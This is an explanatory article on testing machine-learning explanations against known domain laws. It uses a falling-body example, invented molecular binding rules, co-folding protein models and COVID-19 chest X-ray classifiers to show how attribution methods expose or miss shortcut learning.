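# Checking model explanations against known scientific laws

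## What it means to check an explanation against a known law

A machine-learning model is a function whose parameters come from fitting it to examples. It might, for instance, take a chest X-ray and return a probability of pneumonia. Developers usually judge a model by how closely its predictions match the right answers on examples kept out of training. This test doesn't show which parts of the input the predictions depend on, and for a large neural network nobody can find that out just by reading the parameters.

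Researchers have therefore built methods for explaining a model's output. Most of them give each input feature (a pixel, a blood value, a word) a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed. For most tasks, there are no known correct scores to compare these with. In some sciences, though, we know part of the correct answer. For example, heavy and light bodies fall equally fast in a vacuum, and a blood test taken on Friday cannot explain a death on Thursday. These are examples of domain laws, which are constraints from outside the model that limit what the outcome can depend on. A law check compares a model's explanation with a domain law.

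### Right for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic and was in fact responding to its trainer's cues. In *Model Science* (2025) the horse stands for models that are right for the wrong reason, meaning that they predict correctly by relying on patterns with no real bearing on the task. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag that happened to be common in horse photographs. (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez's *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) gave the opposite case its name.)

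The copyright tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the mechanism of interest. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small example network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, so it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

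Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish between these rules. Developers normally split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part, so any regularity in one part also holds in the other. If the intended rule and the shortcut give the same answer on every example that the data source can produce, they have the same error on every test set from that source, however large. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the validation data, which developers use to choose between candidate models, often have the same flaw. When they do, choosing a model this way does not protect against the shortcut either.

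*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) shows how wide the gap can get by auditing a popular collection of real and fake news articles. Published classifiers routinely achieve F1 scores above 0.98 on it, where 1 is perfect. But the real articles all came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so house style is enough to tell them apart. After Verma removed the obvious giveaways, including the agency's name and several thousand duplicates, the score of a simple word-frequency classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. A neural language model reached 0.9993. On a second collection with a different origin, every model ranked true and false claims barely better than chance.

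The most direct remedy is to test the model on labelled examples where the shortcut fails, but someone must first suspect the shortcut and then find or collect those examples. Researchers can sometimes use a domain law to do part of this work in advance.

### A falling body and a misleading scale

Ignoring air resistance, a body released from rest at height $h$ lands after

$$t = \sqrt{2h/g}, \qquad g = 9.81\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

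Mass does not appear in the law for fall time, $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$. But if the mass in kilograms happens to be 0.1 times the height in metres in every recorded drop (0.5 kg from 5 m, 2 kg from 20 m), a model that ignores height and computes $\hat t = \sqrt{20m/g}$ has zero error, because $20m = 2h$ in every row. It also has zero error on any held-out drop that follows the same pattern.

The model's error can be detected from its sensitivity, or gradient, which is how much the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The model's gradient with respect to mass is $\hat t/(2m)$, which for a 2 kg body at 20 m is 2.02/4, or about 0.5 seconds per kilogram. Under the law it should be zero. The gradient with respect to height should be $t/(2h)$, about 0.05 seconds per metre, but the model's is zero. The error appears in the predictions only when a body breaks the pattern.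 For a 1 kg body dropped from 20 m, the model predicts 1.43 s, but the true time is still 2.02 s.

In fact a whole family of models fits the data perfectly. Take

$$\hat t = \sqrt{2\,(wh + (1-w)\,10m)/g}$$

for any weight $w$ between 0 and 1. More drops of the same kind can never pin down $w$, since height and mass never vary separately in them. The law pins it at 1.

Checking an explanation against a law is more useful when knowledge is partial. Anyone who has the full formula can compute the right answer for the 1 kg body and compare it with the model's prediction, without explaining the model. But one can be sure that mass is irrelevant without having a formula for the time, and a doctor can be sure that pneumonia is in the lungs without being able to write down what it looks like. The mass model will make no errors if every future drop follows the same pattern. Its mistaken reliance on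 mass does harm if the pattern can break, or if somebody wants to learn from the model how falling works.

### How the methods score the inputs

Saliency is the oldest of the methods that recur in these comparisons. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by the size of the gradient $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, where $f$ is the model's score for a class and $x_i$ is one pixel value. Many later users keep the gradient's sign. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that weather forecasters obtain the same quantity for their physical simulations from adjoint models.

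A gradient can mislead because it describes the model only at a single point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Input times gradient, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, turns the sensitivity into a contribution. For a linear model without a constant term, it gives the exact amount each input adds to the output. For curved functions, it gives an approximation. In the falling-body case, it assigns the mass 2 × 0.505 = 1.01 s, half of the predicted time.

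Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, repair this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. With a baseline of zero height and zero mass, the mass receives the full 2.02 s.

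SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Start with no inputs known, reveal them one at a time, and record how much the expected output changes at each step. The score of an input is its average change over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the set $S$ of inputs is known, and there are $d$ inputs, this comes to

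$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

SHAP scores depend on what it means for an input to be "known". In the observational version, the unknown inputs take the values that usually go with the known ones. In the interventional version, they vary independently of the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the observational way and then approximated it by assuming independent features, so the name SHAP covers both versions. The difference matters a good deal when checking an explanation against a law. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four health variables and left out body mass index. Its interventional score was zero, but its observational score was not, because body mass index correlates with waist size and the other variables.

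The table shows the methods' results for a 2 kg body dropped from 20 m, for the mass-only model and for a sound model that uses only height. The SHAP rows assume that half the training drops were from 5 m and half from 20 m.

| Method | Mass-only model: height | Mass-only model: mass | Height-only model: height | Height-only model: mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.50 s/kg | 0.05 s/m | 0 |
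| Input times gradient | 0 | 1.01 s | 1.01 s | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 2.02 s | 2.02 s | 0 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 0.50 s | 0.50 s | 0 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.25 s | 0.25 s | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |

Observational SHAP gives the two models identical scores, so a law check that used it would fail both the sound model and the unsound one. Chen and colleagues still see a use for the observational version. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, it recovered more of the true genes than the interventional version did. They think the choice depends on whether one wants to learn about the model or about the world. A law check tests the model, so the interventional version seems the right default. Its drawback is that it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as half a kilogram at 20 m, where a network's behaviour may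 be fairly arbitrary.

Grad-CAM works only on image-like inputs. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that record where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and then display

$$L = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr).$$

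The result is a heat map of the regions that count in favour of the class. The networks they used had a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a patch many pixels wide.

Influence functions score training examples instead of input features, by estimating how adding or removing each one would change a prediction. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into modern machine learning.

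### What a law can constrain

The least demanding constraint is on location, meaning which inputs can matter at all. Only height can matter for the fall, and only the lungs for pneumonia. Stating this constraint takes little knowledge, and even a coarse Grad-CAM map can test it.

A law may also fix the sign of an effect. Falls from higher up take longer, so the gradient of the predicted fall time with respect to height must be positive. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values of gradients, and Grad-CAM drops negative values, so neither kind of map can show that an effect has the wrong sign.

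Determining the size of an effect usually requires an equation or a trusted simulation. At 20 m, an extra metre of height must add 0.05 s, and at 5 m it must add 0.10 s. The model with $w = 0.5$ gives height an effect with the right sign but half the right size.

Time order rules out information that did not exist when the prediction was due. Suppose the data include the speed at impact, $v$. Then $t = v/g$ predicts the duration perfectly, but $v$ cannot be measured until the body lands. Checking this constraint requires only a reliable record of when each value was measured, not any physics.

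The most informative constraint is on functional form. Fall time grows with the square root of height, so four times the height gives twice the time. A straight line through the fall times at 5 m and 20 m uses the right variable with the right sign, and its gradient is exactly right at 11.25 m, but at 80 m it predicts 6.1 s instead of 4.0 s. A comparison at one point can therefore miss an error of form, so the check has to cover a range. For networks that stand in for a physical simulation, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, similarly recommend probing different limits and regimes and relating the failures to the underlying physics.

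### What a verdict assumes

A law check can go wrong in two directions. A false pass clears a model that relies on wrong reasons. A false alarm condemns a model whose reasons are sound. Whether a verdict is right depends on three premises:

- the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computes;
- the law governs this prediction task;
- the suspected shortcut would violate the law.

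Faithfulness is the premise that researchers have studied most, and it can fail even when the software has no bugs. For example, integrated gradients gives mass a score of zero in the mass-only model if the baseline is a 2 kg body at 5 m, because the input has the same mass. A model that uses only mass then passes the check. The score correctly describes the difference between two drops of equal mass, but the check needed to establish whether the model uses mass at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method involves choices like that of the baseline, and that studies should report them along with the scores. It cites earlier work on six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With that much disagreement, the choice of method can easily decide the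 outcome of a check.

A failed check is ambiguous for the same reason. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model from faults in the attribution method. If a heat map highlights the corner of an X-ray, the model may be using the corner, or the method may be highlighting it by mistake.

The premise that the law governs the task is easier to overlook. In air, a stone lands before a leaf, so a model of outdoor drops would be less accurate if it ignored mass. Even in a vacuum, mass can help predict how long a fall takes. Suppose the height readings are off by a metre or two, the scale is exact, and the pattern linking mass to height holds wherever the model will be used. Mass then carries information about the true height, and the best possible predictor uses it. The equation describes what makes a fall long or short,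 whereas the task is to predict the duration from two instrument readings. The same issue arises with images. Sundararajan and colleagues show a butterfly whose classification draws partly on the leaf it sits on, and they accept that context may legitimately contribute. A rule that all attribution must fall on the butterfly would wrongly flag this explanation as a problem.

The last premise matters mainly when a model passes a check. For example, a model that divides impact speed by $g$ has zero gradient with respect to mass, so it passes a check on mass even though it relies on a speed that nobody could have known in time. Delzer and Bender mention a more realistic case, in which networks "detected" cancer from staining patterns peculiar to one laboratory or scanner. Because the stain is on the tissue, checking that attributions fall on tissue would not have revealed the problem.

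### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decided.

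One guideline they draw from this is that neither human judgement nor human-supplied answer keys should be used to measure faithfulness, because both bring in expectations about what the model ought to do. A domain law is also such an expectation, though a much better founded one than most. So an attribution that agrees with the law may correctly report that the model follows it, or it may look physically plausible while the model does something else. Higgs and colleagues give the same warning for Earth science, where an explanation that matches a scientist's prior understanding may still misdescribe the model.

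A researcher who tries several attribution methods and keeps the one whose maps agree best with the physics is selecting for plausibility, which invalidates the check. By that criterion, a method that always returned the textbook answer would rank first, whatever the model did.

Evidence that an explanation is faithful has to come from the model itself. The usual test is to change or erase the inputs that received high scores and see whether the output changes. For the falling body, cutting the mass from 2 kg to 1 kg at a fixed height changes the prediction from 2.02 s to 1.43 s. This confirms, without relying on any law, that the model uses mass. The test is harder with images, because a picture with a region blanked out may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the network's output score may drop for that reason alone.

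Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will prove faithful on every input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), existing tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary by task or model.

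## Molecules whose binding rule is known

Most drugs work by binding to a protein. Chemists would like to know which of millions of candidate molecules will bind to a given protein before they make any of them, and neural networks trained on past measurements can rank the candidates. These networks' explanations are hard to check because chemists often don't know exactly which parts of a molecule are responsible for binding. In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by inventing their own rule for what counted as binding. They labelled real molecules according to the rule and compared the networks' attributions with the atoms in it.

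### Sixteen invented rules

Each of the 16 rules combines up to four fragments, drawn from a set of ten common chemical fragments, using "and", "or" and "not". Under one of the simplest, a molecule binds if it contains a phenyl group (a ring of six carbons). A harder one requires a phenyl, an ether (an oxygen between two carbons) and a primary amine (a nitrogen carrying two hydrogens). The molecules came from Zinc, a database of purchasable compounds.

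To keep shortcuts out of the data, McCloskey and colleagues picked 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent fragments in each rule. For a rule about fragments A and B, that meant 1,200 with both, 1,200 with only A, 1,200 with only B and 1,200 with neither. They held back about 10% of the molecules for testing.

They trained a graph convolution network and a message-passing network on each rule. Both networks represent a molecule as a graph of atoms, repeatedly update each atom's numbers using those of other atoms, and output a probability of binding. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random binder above a random non-binder (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

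Integrated gradients then gave each atom a score, relative to a blank molecule with all features set to zero. A blank molecule ought to get a neutral prediction, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. McCloskey and colleagues' 2018 preprint describes how they fixed the problem. They made two thirds of each training batch blank molecules and labelled half of those as binders, which brought the prediction for the blank to 0.5. The networks also used features of atom pairs, and each atom received half the score of every pair it belonged to.

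To compare the scores with the rule, they computed a second AUC within each molecule. If $R$ is the set of atoms in the rule's fragments, $N$ is the set of all other atoms, and $a_i$ is the score of atom $i$, then, ignoring ties,

$$\text{attribution AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i \in R,\ j \in N) \text{ with } a_i > a_j}{|R|\,|N|}.$$

For fragments that must be absent, they first flipped the signs of the atoms' scores, since those atoms should count against binding. When several sets of atoms were equally correct, as in a molecule with two phenyls, they used the set that gave the best result.

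The graph convolution network had a held-out AUC of at least 0.992 on all 16 rules, but its attribution AUC ranged from 0.67 to 1.00. The table shows McCloskey and colleagues' figures for five of the rules. The "edited" columns give the AUC on a much larger test set, made by adding or removing up to two atoms or bonds in the held-out molecules in nearly every way that valence allows.

| Rule | Graph convolution: held-out | Edited | Attribution | Message passing: held-out | Edited | Attribution |
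|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| No primary amine | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.00 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.77 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.70 | 0.990 | 0.915 | 0.60 |
| Unbranched alkane and primary amine and carbonyl and no ether | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.76 | 0.980 | 0.812 | 0.62 |

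### Molecules that fooled the networks

McCloskey and colleagues wanted to find out whether the low attribution AUCs came from the networks or from integrated gradients, so they used the misplaced scores to look for cases where a network might fail.

One rule defined a binder as any molecule with an amine, an ether and a phenyl. The network correctly classified one molecule as a binder with a probability of 0.97, but the scores were misplaced on several atoms in its rings. McCloskey and colleagues altered those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still contained all three fragments, so it was still a binder, but the network's probability fell to 0.20. Under another rule, the scores highlighted the carbon of a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen), which wasn't part of the rule. Changing the double bond to a single one cut the probability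 from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule still satisfied the rule.

They tried a few edits by hand and found at least one such molecule for every rule without a high attribution AUC. The networks had therefore learned something other than the rule, despite near-perfect test results.

They blame the data. Zinc contains only a small part of all possible molecules, and some fragments in it tend to occur together. Balancing the fragments named in a rule does not balance the unnamed ones that accompany them. For example, if amines in molecules with an ether and a phenyl usually sit right next to a ring, a network can use that closeness as part of its rule without losing accuracy on a random test split from Zinc.

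The edited test set is about 5,000 times larger than the original, yet the graph convolution network scored 0.992 on the amine, ether and phenyl rule. Its failures therefore seem rare even among molecules similar to those in the original test set, and the attributions were a quick way to find them. However, the attribution AUC is a fairly imprecise measure of how bad a network is. On "no primary amine", the message-passing network had a perfect attribution AUC but dropped to 0.944 on the edited molecules, so the attribution check appears to have missed a flaw. On "fluoride and carbonyl", its attribution AUC was only 0.61, but it scored 0.999 on the edited molecules.

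### A hypothesis about a real receptor

McCloskey and colleagues also applied the method to a real drug-discovery dataset for ADRB2, a receptor that responds to adrenaline. One hypothesis is that molecules bind to ADRB2 if they have a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain leading to a charged amine. They relabelled the dataset by this hypothesis, giving 934 binders and 14,290 non-binders, and trained a graph convolution network on the new labels.

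The held-out AUC was 1.0, but the attribution AUC was 0.11, far worse than random scores would get. Only the charged amine consistently stood out, which fits the low attribution AUC fairly well. The rule involves nine atoms, and if the nitrogen ranks above every atom outside the rule while the other eight rank below them all, that would give an attribution AUC of 1/9, or about 0.11. The network could apparently separate the classes using little more than the amine. A small edit that broke the rule left the predicted probability at 0.995.

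This network, trained on these molecules, could not recover the hypothesised rule even though every label followed it. I expect recovering the rule to be at least as hard with noisy measurements. The molecules were real but the labels were not measurements, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true or what a network trained on measured binding would rely on. McCloskey and colleagues recommend simplifying the model or adding training molecules when the test fails.

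### Bad networks and bad explanations

Later benchmarks mostly address the ambiguity of a low score. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared attribution methods on four of the invented rules and several other tasks. Integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) agreed best with the known answers. CAM multiplies each atom's final-layer numbers by the weights that turn them into a prediction. Attention weights, which some networks use to set how much each neighbour counts, did poorly as explanations. The explanations' agreement with the rule also declined late in training, even when the networks showed no overfitting.

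They also planted a shortcut in the training data. The labels depended on a fragment P, but some training molecules with P also contained a second fragment, Q. As the share with both rose, the networks moved towards detecting P and Q together. Unlike comparing explanations with the correct rule, this tests faithfulness, because a faithful method should then highlight Q as well, even though Q isn't in the rule. CAM and integrated gradients did this most consistently.

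In one of their tasks, the networks learned to predict measured solubility in water, but the "correct" atom scores came from a formula for a different quantity, how a compound divides between water and octanol. A network could therefore be penalised for predicting solubility correctly. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) points out the mismatch and suggests training on the water-octanol quantity instead.

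In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand instead of training them, so that each detects one chemical pattern. They found no errors on millions of molecules. This removes the uncertainty about the network, so any misplaced score must come from the explanation method. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 patterns with one version of the final layer, but for only one pattern with another, although both versions classify the molecules perfectly.

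Matuszek and colleagues traced one failure in detail. A carbon outside the pattern scored higher than some atoms inside it, even though removing the carbon had no effect on the output. Partway between the blank molecule and the real one, near the decision threshold, the carbon raised a neighbouring atom's activity and briefly had a positive gradient. Integrated gradients added this to the carbon's score. The researchers then built a network with redundant computations that spread the scores widely without changing its classifications. Hand-set networks are unusual, and the benchmark doesn't show how often trained networks cause the same problem. Even so, an attribution AUC of 0.7 isn't enough evidence against a network, so the case against McCloskey and colleagues' networks rests on the edited molecules.

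### Networks trained on measured binding

For measured data, there are only partial constraints rather than a complete rule. Binding strength depends on both the molecule and the protein, so a network that uses only the molecule (the ligand) can't be modelling their interaction. Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023), in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, trained six kinds of graph network to predict binding strength and found that memorised ligands strongly influenced the predictions, but memorised proteins did not.

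Mastropietro and colleagues examined the 25 most important connections behind each prediction. For a graph convolution network, a method based on Shapley values placed 70% of these inside the ligand and only 23% between the ligand and the protein. A second explanation method put the shares at 51% and 41%. From weak to strong binders, the share of connections linking ligand and protein barely rose under the first method (20% to 22%) but more than doubled under the second (25% to 53%). For one of the six networks, both methods showed a clear rise in this share, to over half. That network wasn't the most accurate, so someone choosing by test error alone would have picked one that relied more on the ligand.

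Other researchers have taken reference answers from experiments. *Structure-Aware Compound-Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* (2025) uses pairs of compounds with a shared core. The atoms that differ should get positive scores in the more active compound and negative scores in the less active one. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (2026) compares attributions with solved structures. In one dataset, four attribution methods all marked nearly 76% of the drug atoms within 2 Å (two ten-billionths of a metre) of the binding pocket as important, but only 15% of those within 3 Å. The networks processed drug and protein separately and never received the structure of the complex, so I think the result is weak evidence that they had learned about binding. A network that had memorised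 which fragments are common in active drugs could highlight the same atoms.

### Changing the binding site

A more direct approach is to change the protein so that binding becomes physically impossible and see whether the prediction changes. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with four co-folding models, including AlphaFold3, in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. Co-folding models predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein and a ligand together, using the protein's amino acid sequence and a description of the ligand.

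Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds the molecule ATP. They replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways:

- with glycine, which removes the side chains;
- with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings fill the pocket;
- with amino acids of very different size and polarity.

After the glycine change, all four models kept ATP in essentially the same position. Even with the pocket full of phenylalanine, two models left ATP entirely inside it, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes. With each change, more than half of the ligands the model had originally placed correctly stayed in place. Selecting confident predictions helped little, since between 42% and 52% of those with confidence above 80 still had the original position, compared with 78% for the unaltered proteins.

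They also checked their own expectations with physical simulations. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the normal protein. After the glycine change, it was still bound 42% of the time because it keeps some contacts with the protein's backbone. After the other two changes, it was never bound. Leaving ATP in place after the glycine change therefore isn't clearly an error, and the other two tests should count most.

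Masters and colleagues also added methyl groups to glucose, one at a time, to block its hydrogen bonds. In their simulations, the sugar was bound 81% of the time with one methyl and 6% with two. Chai-1, one of the four models, moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first methyl, which they describe as the expected response. The other three models barely reacted to the first methyl, so they were arguably closer to the physics at that step.

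No natural protein has 11 such mutations at once, so the models are far outside their training data. They also have to put the ligand somewhere, although they could put it elsewhere on the protein's surface. Another cause, according to Masters and colleagues, is that co-folding models rely heavily on related sequences and structures from databases, and a search with the mutated protein will probably return the same relatives as before. I don't think these points are enough to defend the claim that the models have learned the physics of binding, but they do make the result less informative about ordinary predictions.

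Related problems appear with less extreme inputs. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predicted structural changes from single mutations with measured ones. AlphaFold3 and the newer Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy, particularly for mutations with large effects. *Pearl* (2025), the report on another co-folding model, describes an inhibitor of a coronavirus enzyme that both Pearl and Boltz-2 put in the wrong part of the pocket, near where inhibitors sit in the training structures.

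*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) examines the range of structures that Boltz-2 can generate for a given input, including rare ones. The method makes small random changes to the noise from which the model builds a structure, steers the search towards rare shapes, and corrects for the steering to estimate their probabilities under the model. Boltz-2 produced physically reasonable changes of shape but favoured states close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics but has also memorised some of its training data.

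### Reading attributions and changing inputs

*A Small Step Toward Generalizability* (2023) argues that the only way to prove affirmatively that a network has learned physical interactions is to observe which inputs it uses. Given Matuszek and colleagues' results, "proof" seems too strong a word for what an attribution provides. Changing the input and comparing the model's output with a reliable expectation avoids this problem because it requires no explanation method.

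On the other hand, changing the input gives a narrower answer than an attribution does. The CDK2 tests show that the models respond too little to the side chains in the pocket, but not what the predictions depend on instead. Database relatives are a plausible guess, which one could test by altering those inputs separately. An attribution covers all the inputs at once, works on ordinary examples, and can suggest where to look. McCloskey and colleagues used attribution scores to choose which atoms to edit, then used the invented rule to determine the right answer for the edited molecule. For a real protein, the right answer has to come from a simulation or a laboratory measurement.

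## Chest X-ray classifiers checked against anatomy

For chest X-ray classifiers, the domain law is that the signs of a disease lie in certain tissues, such as the lungs for pneumonia or the heart for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The law limits only location, so a network violates it by relying on a hospital's name in the corner of the image, but not by relying on something irrelevant inside the lungs.

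Even as a rule about location, the law is imprecise. In a frontal X-ray, parts of the lungs lie behind the heart and the diaphragm, and an effusion is fluid around the lungs, not in them. High attribution just outside the outline of the lungs may therefore be sound, while high attribution on a printed letter is much harder to defend.

### COVID-19 detectors and the letters in the corner

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, traced much of this success to the data. The positive images typically came from one collection and the negatives from another. In the dataset they assembled, 408 positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negatives came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference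 between the collections then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Other groups had published instructions instead of trained networks, so the team built and audited hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

DeGrave and colleagues first tested the networks without an explanation method. They ran them on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did badly on the first collection. The researchers then checked whether the drop had a more innocent cause. Simpler networks generalised no better, so complexity wasn't the cause. Because some infected patients have clear lungs, the researchers also tried counting a Spanish image as positive only if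 a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

The team used expected gradients to find out what the networks had relied on, since a drop in accuracy doesn't show this. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines (here, X-rays of patients without COVID-19). The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. In the heat map for one positive image, the brightest areas were the bottom corners.

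These heat maps were the only attributions in the audit. DeGrave and colleagues used them to identify features the classifier might rely on, then tested those features by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, a roughly million-fold increase in the odds, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect than the markers on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

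The team also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the opacity of the lungs, which makes medical sense, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. This is weaker evidence of shortcuts than the swaps, because each altered image can contain both changes that make medical sense and changes that don't.

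Testing at other hospitals can also miss shortcuts, because a shortcut that works everywhere causes no drop in performance. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back, in X-rays from new hospitals. The networks could use either feature as a shortcut if it correlates with infection at both the original and the new hospitals. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. That estimate rests on the tests at new hospitals and the possibility of shared shortcuts, because the heat maps don't measure how much accuracy depends on each feature.

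A later comparison supports their view that the data were the main problem. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues retrained ten published designs on X-rays from 25 UK hospitals. The AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 on held-out images from the same database and from 0.65 to 0.78 in Leeds, which had contributed no training images. The networks therefore performed about as well at a new British site, but their accuracy was modest everywhere. On a Spanish collection the AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.71, though differences in how the images were labelled may explain part of that decline.

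### Planted artefacts and six explanation methods

DeGrave and colleagues had to infer which shortcuts their networks used. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted the shortcuts themselves, which allowed them to score the explanations. Their networks learned to detect cardiomegaly in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. For each experiment, they added one of three artefacts to some of the positive images:

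- a hospital tag in the lower left corner;
- bright vertical lines, like those caused by foreign material in the light path;
- a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image.

The share of positive images with the artefact was 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%, and the negative images had no artefact. The test images followed the same pattern, so relying on the artefact would not lower a model's accuracy. The AUC rose with the share and was almost 1 at 100%.

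Five of the six explanation methods explain the predictions of an ordinary trained network, a ResNet50. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation both use gradients, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. LIME alters patches of the image and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. SHAP also scored patches instead of single pixels. Gifsplanation generates a version of the X-ray that shifts the network's prediction towards the opposite diagnosis. The sixth method, Attri-Net, is itself a classifier. It produces a map for each disease and computes its prediction from that map by logistic regression, so the explanation is part of the computation.

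Sun and colleagues scored the methods only on images whose prediction flipped when they added or removed the artefact, using at most 100 images per evaluation. On these images, the network certainly relied on the artefact. If $C$ is the set of pixels that the artefact covers and $T$ is the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions, the first score is

$$\text{confounder sensitivity} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}.$$

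The first score should be near 0 for a network trained without the artefact and rise as reliance on the artefact grows. A map of random numbers would score about 0.1. The second score is the correlation between the maps for the same X-ray with and without the artefact. It should fall as reliance grows, because a map that stays the same when the prediction flips can't be explaining the prediction.

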